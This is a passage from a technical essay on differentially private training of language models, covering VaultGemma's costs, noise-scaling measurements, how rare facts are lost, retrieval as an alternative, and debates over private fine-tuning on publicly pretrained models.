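In another test, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned only on older articles and again asked about the new topics. This time the private models did better, with median scores on AI topics of 28.6 at ε = 16 and 29.2 at ε = 8, compared with 18.8 without DP. Ordinary fine-tuning may have made the model worse on topics outside its new data. The private models' medians were also slightly higher than in the main experiment, where they had trained on the relevant articles. If these numbers are reliable, the private models learned almost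 nothing from those articles. But some averages in the same table are impossibly high given the quartiles, so at least part of the table must be wrong.

For private pretraining, Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with four models:

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters, ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 49.4 | 50.3 |
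| Gemma (2 billion) | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 39.1 |

None of these models is an exact non-private counterpart to VaultGemma. Gemma 3 used different training data. The other two Gemma models have about twice as many parameters, although Gemma 2 used the same data mixture as VaultGemma. GPT-2 XL is from 2019 and can't have seen the science articles, yet it did about as well on them as VaultGemma, whose training data probably included them. But VaultGemma scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-2 XL on AI topics. Far more web pages discuss products like ChatGPT than follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. The results fit the idea that private pretraining mainly loses rare facts, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't count how often the facts appeared in VaultGemma's data.

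### How often must a fact appear?

They controlled the frequency of facts in a smaller experiment with GPT-2. They invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 even 60 weren't enough. A version without pretraining needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any smaller ε. (For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 7 in one place and 30 in another.)

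Most of the failure in this experiment comes from DP-SGD, not from the definition of differential privacy, which doesn't require such large losses. All the answers came from a list of 30 made-up words. A method could read a fact once, store the right word with 95% probability, and otherwise store one of the other 29 at random. That would satisfy differential privacy at ε ≈ 6.4, the strictest setting in the experiment, where GPT-2 learned nothing from 60 copies of a fact. This method works only because it is given the locations of the facts and the possible answers, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

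That leaves room for better methods, but larger batches may not be enough. A larger batch reduces the noise relative to patterns that many examples share, such as grammar. It helps much less with a single fact, because that fact's share of the average gradient shrinks as fast as the noise. A private model could therefore approach ordinary models in fluency but remain well behind on rare facts.

### Does more data solve the problem?

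One argument that the accuracy loss will shrink is that facts worth knowing tend to appear on many pages, while a detail that appears once is more likely to be private or useless. If so, losing single examples would do little harm. More data also turns some single examples into repeated ones. In Feldman's calculations with 5,000 subpopulations, increasing the data from 10,000 to 50,000 examples reduces the accuracy loss from limited memorisation from 3.5 points to 1.5.

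But collecting more data also brings in new rare cases. If the number of subpopulations grows fivefold along with the data, the accuracy loss in Feldman's calculations falls only to 3.1 points. In the email example, ignoring single examples lowers accuracy by 6.7 points with 10,000 emails but only 0.8 points with 100,000, because nearly all the uncommon requests have by then appeared several times. With a million emails, the loss rises again to 3.3 points, because many of the oddities have now appeared exactly once and together they make up a noticeable share of future emails.

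Whether the accuracy loss keeps shrinking for language models depends on whether new rare cases keep appearing. A task with a fixed set of cases, like forwarding emails in a small company, will eventually run out of new ones. The web probably won't, since people keep writing about new events, products and places. Average accuracy may also understate what a model loses by not remembering rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that remembering rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

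### Looking facts up instead

A model can search a separate store, such as a collection of web pages or a hospital's records, and use what it finds in its answer, so it doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Feldman's argument still applies to the model and the store together, because one of them has to retain the rare examples if the answers are to be accurate. But the store's operator can restict access so that only a patient's doctor sees the patient's record, and can delete the newsletter if the woman objects. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits what every user can learn from the model, including those who have a right to know.

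Retrieval works better for facts than for skills. A model can look up the capital of a country, but it has to learn from examples how to read an unusual dialect or follow an uncommon style of proof. If these skills appear only a few times in the training data, retrieval may not make up for what the model loses through private training.

Using a store also moves part of the privacy problem from the model to the store, which holds the original text. A mistake in the access controls, or a user who tricks the model into repeating what it has retrieved, can expose a whole document. An operator could add noise to the answers to make them differentially private, but each answer then uses up some of the privacy budget. Ramesh and colleagues describe keeping such guarantees over many queries as an unsolved problem. They cite a 2026 finding by Joo and colleagues that adding this kind of noise also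 makes models with retrieval state more falsehoods. For encyclopaedia articles and other public facts, the store needs no such protection, and retrieval could supply much of what a privately trained model has failed to learn.

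## What private training of language models costs, and how the cost scales

The formulas for how much privacy reduces accuracy mostly apply to convex loss functions, and nobody knows how often most facts appear in web text. Researchers therefore have to train language models with different amounts of noise and measure how much worse they become. The most detailed measurements come from Google, which trained a series of small models and used the results to plan VaultGemma.

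### Measuring the effect of noise

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words in a passage. They used models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and trained them for up to 128,000 updates. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from about 0.0000001 to about 0.016, and also trained without noise.

Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, which is far too few for good private training. But different batch sizes can give the same noise-batch ratio. A ratio of 0.00001 could come from a noise multiplier of 1 with batches of 100,000, or from a multiplier of 5 with batches of 500,000. McKenna and colleagues assumed that a model would learn about equally well in both cases, so they could train it once and then calculate which combinations of privacy budget, batch size and number of people would give that ratio. They interpolated between their measurements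 to estimate the loss for other model sizes, training lengths and noise levels, and searched for the best way to use a given amount of computation.

This shortcut works if the privacy noise is much larger than the chance differences between batches. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), a study of a training algorithm called Muon, supports this assumption. In its language model experiments, the noise was 26 to 192 times as large as the most that chance differences could contribute. The same calculation for VaultGemma gives a ratio of about 27.

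The assumption is only approximately true. At a fairly high noise level, the smallest BERT model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 sequences but a worse 4.06 with batches of 8,192, although the noise-batch ratio was the same. McKenna and colleagues ruled out several explanations, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and found the same pattern with separate software, but they couldn't explain it. The loss barely changed between batches of 2,048 and 8,192, so the error is probably small, but it would make private training with huge batches look slightly better than it is.

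### Smaller models and more text

A common rule for using computation efficiently in training without privacy is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues find that the best ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. For the same amount of computation, the best private model therefore typically has at most a tenth as many parameters as the best ordinary model. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, a private model should have around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion under the ordinary rule.

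The computation needed to train a language model is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Private training needs large batches to reduce the noise, so with a fixed amount of computation, the model must be smaller or trained for fewer updates.

Choosing these settings badly wastes computation. In one comparison, every model was trained with 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. A model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, close to what the ordinary rule suggests, did very poorly at most privacy budgets. The best settings matched the strongest of three standard configurations with a fifth of the computation, and matched the 335-million-parameter model with less than a hundredth. Researchers who used settings from ordinary training would have blamed privacy for a loss of accuracy that better settings could have avoided.

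Even at ε = 1,000, a guarantee too weak to give meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio in training without privacy.

### Where more computation stops helping

An ordinary model keeps improving as its developer adds computation, parameters and text. A private model trained on a fixed number of people's data improves only up to a point. McKenna and colleagues estimate the following losses at that point, assuming that each person contributes one sequence:

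| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

A loss of 2.26 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.36 corresponds to about four. In the table, training on data from ten times as many people gives almost exactly the same loss at ε = 4 as the smaller dataset gives at ε = 64. A developer with enough contributors can therefore offer a fairly strong privacy guarantee instead of a nearly meaningless one, with almost no change in loss.

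To see why computation stops helping, consider what happens as the batches grow. At first the noise multiplier σ hardly has to change, so doubling the batch nearly halves the noise on the average gradient. But larger batches include each person more often, and eventually σ has to grow in proportion to the batch. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* gives an approximation for this situation, where B is the batch size, N the number of people and T the number of updates:

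σ ≈ c · (B/N) · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The constant c is about √2 when ε is small. Dividing by the batch size B gives the noise-batch ratio, c · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (εN), which doesn't depend on B. The ratio can't go below this value without more people (larger N), a weaker guarantee (larger ε or δ) or fewer updates (smaller T).

McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best settings for 100 million people at ε = 1 are a model with 130 million parameters and 58,000 updates with batches of 220,000 people. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the noise floor is about 0.000015, and these batches already reach it. Putting all 100 million people into every batch would take about 450 times as much computation without reducing the noise. Oversized batches can even reduce privacy in practice. At ε = 8 and a fixed amount of computation, McKenna and colleagues found batch sizes beyond which both the loss and the calculated risk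 of membership inference increased. The risk can increase while ε stays the same because ε describes the guarantee at only one value of δ.

The estimates also show only roughly where more computation stops helping. For 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues give about 10²⁰ operations in one place and 5.2 × 10²¹ in another. The curve flattens gradually, so the exact point depends partly on how small an improvement still counts.

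Their best-known estimate is that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, a generous ε of about 10, and about 10²³ operations. Without privacy, a similar effort could produce a model with around 20 billion parameters from about 2 billion examples. The estimate extrapolates from experiments whose largest model had 778 million parameters. It is also for a larger model than their own results favor, since the best model for a billion people has only about 330 million parameters, even at ε = 64. But they found that a wide range of model sizes gives almost the same loss, so a billion parameters might still be a reasonable choice.

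### How Google trained VaultGemma

The billion-parameter VaultGemma meets the requirement of a billion contributors only because its privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, each counted as one contributor, instead of to people. Its training data contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences.

According to *VaultGemma*, training took 100,000 updates with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The model therefore processed

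100,000 × 517,989 × 1,024 ≈ 53 trillion tokens.

That is about four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter, more than 2,600 times the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run, so the gap from current practice is smaller. Under the usual rule, the same total of about 3 × 10²³ operations could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

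Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 specialised chips. For each parameter update, every chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times over. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches practical. As a result, VaultGemma can process only about 1,000 tokens of text at once.

Random sampling produces batches of varying size, which is inconvenient for such hardware. Google kept the size constant by padding small batches with empty sequences and trimming large ones, and accounted for this in the privacy calculation. The padding took up less than 2% of each batch. Google could therefore use random sampling for VaultGemma, rather than follow the common practice of shuffling the data but claiming the stronger privacy guarantee of random sampling.

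McKenna and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of larger batches starts to fade at a batch size of around N√(ε/T). With VaultGemma's settings, that is about 57 million sequences, more than a hundred times its actual batch size. Google could have reduced the noise much further with the same data and the same privacy guarantee by using more computation to train on larger batches.

If the guarantee covered everything a person had written, extra computation would probably stop reducing the noise much sooner. With a billion people, ε = 2 and the same number of updates, the noise floor would be about 0.0000011, just below VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio of 0.0000012. A trainer could therefore match VaultGemma's noise while protecting whole people, using batches a few times larger, but could then hardly reduce the noise further without more people, a weaker guarantee or fewer updates. The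 two models might still differ in quality, because a sample of each person's text might give a more informative gradient than one sequence does. The calculation suggests that a guarantee for whole people may be feasible at this size.

### How much worse is VaultGemma?

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, two of the unprotected models that Ramesh and colleagues also used. Google's model card lists the same scores for VaultGemma. All the numbers below are percentages, and chance is the score from picking an answer at random:

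| Test | Chance | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-c (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
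| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, open answers) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test, but the gap varies widely. With chance scores subtracted, VaultGemma's score is about 80% of Gemma 3's on SocialIQA, around two thirds on PIQA and BoolQ, 28% on TriviaQA and only 11% on ARC-c. The BoolQ figure may be too high, because a model could score above 50% by always giving the more common answer. The low TriviaQA score is consistent with evidence that private training mainly loses rare facts, but a model can also do badly at trivia because it is weaker in general.

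Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to unprotected models from about five years earlier, which is fair as a rough summary. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 at trivia and worse at continuing passages, and the two were close on several other tests. I would not put much weight on the ARC-c row, because GPT-2's score there looks wrong. It is higher than Gemma 3's, even though GPT-2 was 20 points behind Gemma 3 on the easier questions from the same collection.

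Gemma 3 isn't a matched control, even though *VaultGemma* calls it the non-private counterpart. The two models were trained on different data, and VaultGemma's training recipe and most of its architecture are older, so some of the difference in scores would probably exist without any privacy protection. *VaultGemma* doesn't report a matched control, which would use the same architecture, data and sequence length without the clipping and the noise.

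Even that control would measure only how much worse a billion-parameter model becomes when its developer makes it private. A company deciding how to spend its computing budget would want to compare VaultGemma with the best unprotected model it could train for the same money, which might have tens of billions of parameters. The performance gap between those two models is surely much larger than the one in the table.

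### A minimum level of noise

Better planning can reduce the cost of DP-SGD, but some noise has to remain. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit for one pass over shuffled data with M updates. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the privacy loss κ is at least (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). Here κ describes how well an attacker can tell whether one example was in the training data. Someone who merely guesses has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1. The best attacker can reduce that sum to 1 − √2 · κ or less.

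The proof assumes the attacker that differential privacy normally allows for, who can subtract the contributions of all other examples from each update. If the example was absent, this leaves M random numbers that typically lie within about 1 of zero. If it was present, one of those numbers is higher by 1/σ, since a shuffled example is used in exactly one update per pass. The attacker doesn't know which update that is, so the simplest test is to look at the largest number. The largest of M random numbers is usually a little below √(2 ln M), so when 1/σ is greater than this, the raised number tends to stand out.

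VaultGemma's training took about 24,500 updates per pass over the data, which gives a threshold of 0.22. Using all 100,000 updates as M would give 0.21. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61, nearly three times the threshold, so the limit didn't restrict it. However, the theorem covers only a single pass, and VaultGemma made four. Ertan and van Dijk leave the limit for several passes as an open problem, but training would need at least as much noise because more passes give the attacker more chances.

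The limit is weaker than the word "fundamental" suggests, because the theorem doesn't rule out using less noise than the threshold and still having ε = 2. With 24,500 updates, the theorem's second option requires the two error rates to add up to at most 0.54, and a guarantee of ε = 2 allows a sum as low as 0.24. For noise below the threshold, the formula implies only that ε is at least about 1, or about 0.6 with the random sampling that VaultGemma used.

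But noise at the formula's threshold can be far too low for a useful guarantee, as Ertan and van Dijk show with exact privacy calculations. For 120,000 news articles shuffled into batches of 128, it gives an ε of at least 22 after one pass and at least 250 after 25 passes.

Ertan and van Dijk stress that the threshold falls very slowly as the data grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for 1.3 million images and still 0.17 for 5.8 billion. They conclude that a larger dataset alone can't overcome the problem. That holds for the noise multiplier, but the harm to learning depends on the noise-batch ratio. A multiplier of 0.17 with batches of 256 gives a ratio of about 0.00066. VaultGemma's multiplier was more than three times higher, but its ratio was about 560 times lower because its batches were 2,000 times larger.

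Larger batches reduce M, the number of updates in a pass, but this raises the threshold only slightly because the threshold depends on the logarithm of M. On the news articles, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raises the threshold from 0.27 to 0.30, while the noise on the average gradient falls by a factor of more than three. After ten passes, noise at the threshold lowered the accuracy of a language model with 136 million parameters from 90.7% to 53.9% with batches of 128, but only from 89.1% to 84.1% with batches of 512. After 25 passes, the losses were 8.8 and 7.5 points, so the benefit of larger batches was much less clear. These numbers probably overstate the damage, because Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for models without noise and kept them when they added it.

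With large batches, the limit therefore depends on how much computation a developer can afford. Larger batches mean fewer updates in the same number of passes over the data, so the model may not learn enough. Keeping the number of updates the same makes the computation grow with the batch size. A developer with plenty of data can pay for this, as Google did, but one with 120,000 articles will soon have used every article many times.

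### Private models since VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was, to Google's knowledge, the largest open language model trained privately from scratch. No larger one seems to have appeared in the research literature by October 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the only privately pretrained model it mentions is VaultGemma.

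Recent work has instead tried to make larger models easier to train. Developers normally find a good learning rate, the size of each step in training, by testing several values on a small model. They then use established rules to adjust that rate for a larger one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that these rules fail when the privacy noise is strong. Useful gradients are concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them, so in a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the noise relative to the signal grows like √n. If developers lower the learning rate only to keep the whole update the same size, the useful part of the update shrinks toward zero as the model gets wider.

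The proposed solution is to adjust the noise and clipping in the small model so that each layer has the same ratio of noise to signal as in the large one. With that change, learning rates found on small models did at least as well on larger ones, including models similar to GPT-2, as rates tuned for each model separately. Reusing learning rates this way saves computation but doesn't lower the noise that privacy requires.

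A model's size alone seems to increase the harm from noise much less than worst-case theory allows. Making every layer four times wider gives a model about 16 times as many parameters. Under the worst-case theory for convex losses, the loss added by privacy could then grow by a factor of √16, or 4. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the noise doubles relative to the signal. In one of the formulas that McKenna and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the harm from a given noise-batch ratio grows by only about 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because they describe a bound on the loss, the strength of the noise and the measured loss. Larger private models are expensive mainly because every training example takes more computation, which leaves less for the large batches that reduce the noise.

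### Does the gap close?

For a model of a given size, the measurements suggest that private training can work almost as well as training without noise. McKenna and colleagues plotted loss against noise on logarithmic scales and got S-shaped curves. At very low noise levels, reducing the noise further makes little difference. With data from a billion people, even ε = 1 gives an estimated loss of 1.36, not far above the 1.20 at ε = 64. Clipping may also raise the loss, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much, because the runs without noise used clipping too.

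The gap between private models and the best unprotected ones widens as computation grows. For a fixed number of people and a fixed ε, a private model's loss levels off, while unprotected models keep improving with more parameters and text. To keep up, private training would need more and more privacy units. VaultGemma's type of guarantee protects sequences, which are plentiful, so it leaves room for considerably larger models. If the unit is a person, going from a billion people to all eight billion on Earth would lower the noise floor only to about an eighth of its level, at a fixed ε and number of updates, and DP-SGD could then lower it no further.

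It is unclear where the levelling off would begin for models much larger than VaultGemma. In McKenna and colleagues' estimates, the best model has about 330 million parameters in all eight of the most favourable combinations of people and privacy budget. One of the models they trained was that size, and their method interpolates between only six sizes. In six of the eight cases, the best training length is between 93,000 and 110,000 updates, not far below the 128,000 they ran. Part of the flattening in the last row of the table may therefore come from the limits of the experiment. They also had trouble finding a simple formula for the effect of noise, which makes extrapolation riskier.

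VaultGemma is one successful test of the method. Google refined the method for this model by trying seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level, and by doing separate runs of five different lengths. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the method works for models of about a billion parameters, but little evidence that it works for models a hundred times larger. Even a 1% error can matter, because the estimated losses for a billion people at ε = 4 and ε = 16 differ by less than that.

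The original experiments also used one family of models, one dataset and one private training algorithm. They covered less than one pass over the data, whereas VaultGemma was trained for four. McKenna and colleagues think their results best describe a case in which a fixed number of people each supply an endless stream of new text, which is more than most people write.

Finally, the curves predict average loss, which depends mostly on common words and patterns, so they reveal little about how many rare facts a private model fails to learn. Every point on the curves comes from DP-SGD with a standard optimiser, so they can't rule out a better algorithm. *VaultGemma* expects further research on private training methods to narrow the gap, which is plausible given the savings from choosing better model and batch sizes alone.

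## Can public data remove the cost of privacy?

Training a language model with DP from scratch, as Google did with VaultGemma, takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, organisations usually start with a model already trained without DP on web text, then fine-tune it with DP on their own sensitive data, such as patient records or customers' messages. The model has already learned grammar and general knowledge from the public text, so it only has to learn the task from the private data. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) was an early test of this approach. Fine-tuning also takes little computation. Ramesh and colleagues needed only about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to fine-tune each of their private models.

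### How well private fine-tuning works

Two papers from October 2021 made the approach popular: Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, and Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, on four standard classification tasks with between about 60,000 and 400,000 training examples. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the non-private results from Yu and colleagues:

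| Task | No DP | Yu and colleagues, ε = 6.7 | Li, Tramèr and colleagues, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 92.2 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 94.7 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Average | 93.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Privacy at ε = 6.7 therefore lowered average accuracy by about three points. According to Yu and colleagues, the best earlier private method had averaged 83.9% at ε = 8. Much of the improvement probably came from a better pretrained model, since the earlier method averages about 89% with RoBERTa-Large in a comparison by Li, Tramèr and colleagues.

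Li, Tramèr and colleagues also got their best private results with large batches and large learning rates, although developers usually fine-tune with small ones. They recast classification as the fill-in-the-blank task used in pretraining, adding "It is ___" to each film review and comparing the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". At ε = 3, this raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa-Base from 86.1% to 91.9%. They also traced one earlier set of poor results for private fine-tuning to a software bug.

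Generating text with DP was harder than classifying it. When GPT-2 was used to describe restaurants from tables of facts, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions, was 69.5 without privacy and 63.2 at ε = 8. GPT-2 trained with DP on the same data but without pretraining scored only about 24. In a test of casual conversation, people rated a larger model's replies 3.26 on average without privacy and 3.09 at ε = 8, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Human-written replies averaged 3.74.

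Yu and colleagues also found that larger models lost less accuracy. On MNLI, private training lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 points for RoBERTa-Large. This surprised them because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains.

Progress since then has been slower. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, still describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. Their method fine-tunes only the layers that best tolerate noise. It generates artificial examples with DP so that it can compare layers without using more privacy budget each time. It then fine-tunes different sets of layers on those examples, adding the most harmful noise of the expected size, and keeps the set that does best. At ε = 5, this raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M on four language tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%. RoBERTa-Large, which is about the same size, had reached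 around 90% on similar tasks five years earlier, so the choice of pretrained model can matter far more than the private method.

Sha and colleagues say the problem is especially severe for large models, which seems to conflict with the 2021 results. But noise may harm large models more and they may still perform better than small ones, because they start from a better position.

### Why pretraining helps so much

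Fine-tuning works at noise levels far too high for pretraining. If a company fine-tunes a model for 1,000 updates on 60,000 examples at ε = 3, the noise-floor formula gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.00085, roughly 700 times VaultGemma's.

*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) proposes that training has to find a good valley in the loss before it can descend to the bottom, and that finding one is the hard part when the gradients are noisy. Pretraining on public data can find a good valley even if that data differs somewhat from the private data, and a few noisy steps are then enough to adapt the model.

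Changing fewer parameters during fine-tuning may also help, but it can't be the main explanation. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained small additions with less than 1% as many parameters, so the noise couldn't disturb most of what the model had already learned. But Li, Tramèr and colleagues did about as well when they trained every parameter. On the restaurant task at ε = 8, training all of GPT-2 gave a BLEU score of 63.2, and LoRA, a method that trained only about 0.1% as many parameters, gave 63.4. Another method with few trainable parameters scored only 49.3. The number of directions that affect the loss probably matters more, as in the earlier experiment where a private model did equally well with its gradients restricted to 100 directions.

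### Is web text public?

The best-known criticism of this approach is *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022). Tramèr had worked on one of the 2021 papers and Kamath on the other, so both knew the approach well.

Their main objection is that text on the web can be accessible to everyone and still be private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strong privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1. Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that it protected all the messages and that the number came from the pretraining data. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can reproduce his number because it appeared online with some technical documents.

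Other people never chose to publish their data. GPT-2's training data included a log of a private group chat about politics, and the participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues worry that if people see models advertised as private leak data like this, they will also stop trusting differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in the US census.

Yu and colleagues had already replied in a footnote that the pretrained models were public, so any loss of privacy had already happened. That is a fair defence of an experiment with GPT-2 but a weaker one of a popular product, which could reveal the number to many people who would never have searched for it. It also doesn't justify training the next model on the same kind of text. Tramèr and colleagues compare the model's developer to a person who collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place,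 which does harm even if every detail was already online. On that view, the developer can share the blame with the website that published the number.

Developers could instead pretrain on carefully selected text, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose owners have agreed to its use. Li, Tramèr and colleagues recommend more selective collections for real applications. But much of pretraining's benefit currently comes from the huge size of unfiltered datasets, and Tramèr and colleagues consider it an open question whether selected text would work as well. A company could also fine-tune VaultGemma, so that both stages of training have a DP guarantee, but it would start from a weaker model.

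### Do the tests measure private learning?

The good results may also depend on the test data resembling the pretraining data. The best private classifier trained only on ImageNet that Tramèr and colleagues cite classifies 39.4% of images correctly at ε = 8. With pretraining on four billion web images, private fine-tuning reaches 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as a non-private model trained only on ImageNet. But ImageNet and the pretraining set both consist of ordinary pictures from the internet. In a more extreme case, OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly without training on them. Its privacy guarantee for CIFAR-10 is therefore perfect, but it has learned nothing from the supposedly private data.

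The language experiments have the same weakness, since they take models trained on web text and fine-tune them on more of it. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data covers the sensitive tasks people care about, so pretraining solves most of the problem. In "Privacyland", public data doesn't cover those tasks. As evidence for Privacyland, they cite a large image model that, without fine-tuning, scored 59.6% on a set of medical images, a little better than guessing.

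Later evidence is more favourable. Another group pretrained a model on general images, fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays and other data, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence for Transfermania, but point out that the experiment didn't include private training from scratch, so we can't tell how much the pretraining contributed. That might not matter to a hospital, as long as the final model is accurate.

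For language models, the answer probably depends on what the model must learn from the private data. A pretrained model can already recognize praise, so it needs little further training to classify film reviews. When Ramesh and colleagues tried to teach a model new facts from Wikipedia, private fine-tuning preserved much less of the improvement. With a publicly pretrained model, a clinic that wants to sort its letters by department may lose little accuracy by training privately, while one that wants the model to learn from its rarest cases may lose more.

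### Sending private data to a server

The third objection is that the best results come from models too large to run on a phone. To use one, people may have to send their messages to a company's server. Tramèr and colleagues compare this with a smaller model that runs on the user's own device but protects its training data less well. Choosing the large model gives more privacy to the people in the fine-tuning data and less to the people who use it.

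A similar problem can arise during training. Customers can reach closed models only through a provider's servers, and *LLM-CEG* (2026) cites a finding by Hanke and colleagues that methods for privately adapting these models reveal queries or training data to the provider. An organisation can avoid this by fine-tuning an open model on its own machines, though open models are often less capable.

I think this objection is the weakest of the three as an argument against private fine-tuning, because it applies to any large model on a server, with or without DP. It has also become somewhat weaker as small models have improved, which Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper.

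### Protecting whole people

The privacy guarantees in the 2021 results cover one training example at a time. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used emails from the Enron Corporation to test protection for all the emails a person had written. Half the senders contributed no more than two emails, but one contributed 5,049, so protecting single emails would have left that person with almost no privacy guarantee.

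There are two main ways to protect a whole person with DP-SGD. The trainer can keep at most k of each person's examples, then add enough noise to hide all k together. Or the trainer can draw a random batch of people, average the gradients of several examples from each person, and clip that average before adding noise. The second method did slightly better in most of Chua and colleagues' comparisons. The table gives its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so lower is better. For the book summaries, the privacy unit was a book:

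| Privacy budget | Emails, per sender | Summaries, per book |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| ε = 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| ε = 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| ε = 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No noise | 18.6 | 24.1 |

On the emails, the model's perplexity was about 50% higher at ε = 8 than without noise. The gap for the summaries looks smaller, but the private scores hardly improve between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8, so the private models may have learned very little from the summaries, which cover only about 180 books. The emails came from around 18,000 senders, which is also few for private training. Chua and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 here, so a better pretrained model might narrow both gaps.

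*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) explains when it helps to average each person's gradients before clipping. Suppose a person has 16 examples whose gradients all have length 1. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 1/4. The trainer can then clip at 1/4 instead of 1 and add a quarter as much noise. If the gradients all point the same way, the average still has length 1 and the trainer gains nothing. The method therefore works best when each person writes about many different things.

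Charles and colleagues also calculated the privacy guarantee for the first method more precisely. Under the general rule for group privacy, ε grows exponentially with the number of examples per person at a fixed δ. Under their exact calculation for DP-SGD, ε grew almost linearly in the cases they tested. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier work added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' warning about secrets repeated in several emails is therefore too pessimistic if a trainer uses the better calculation, although each repetition still weakens the guarantee.

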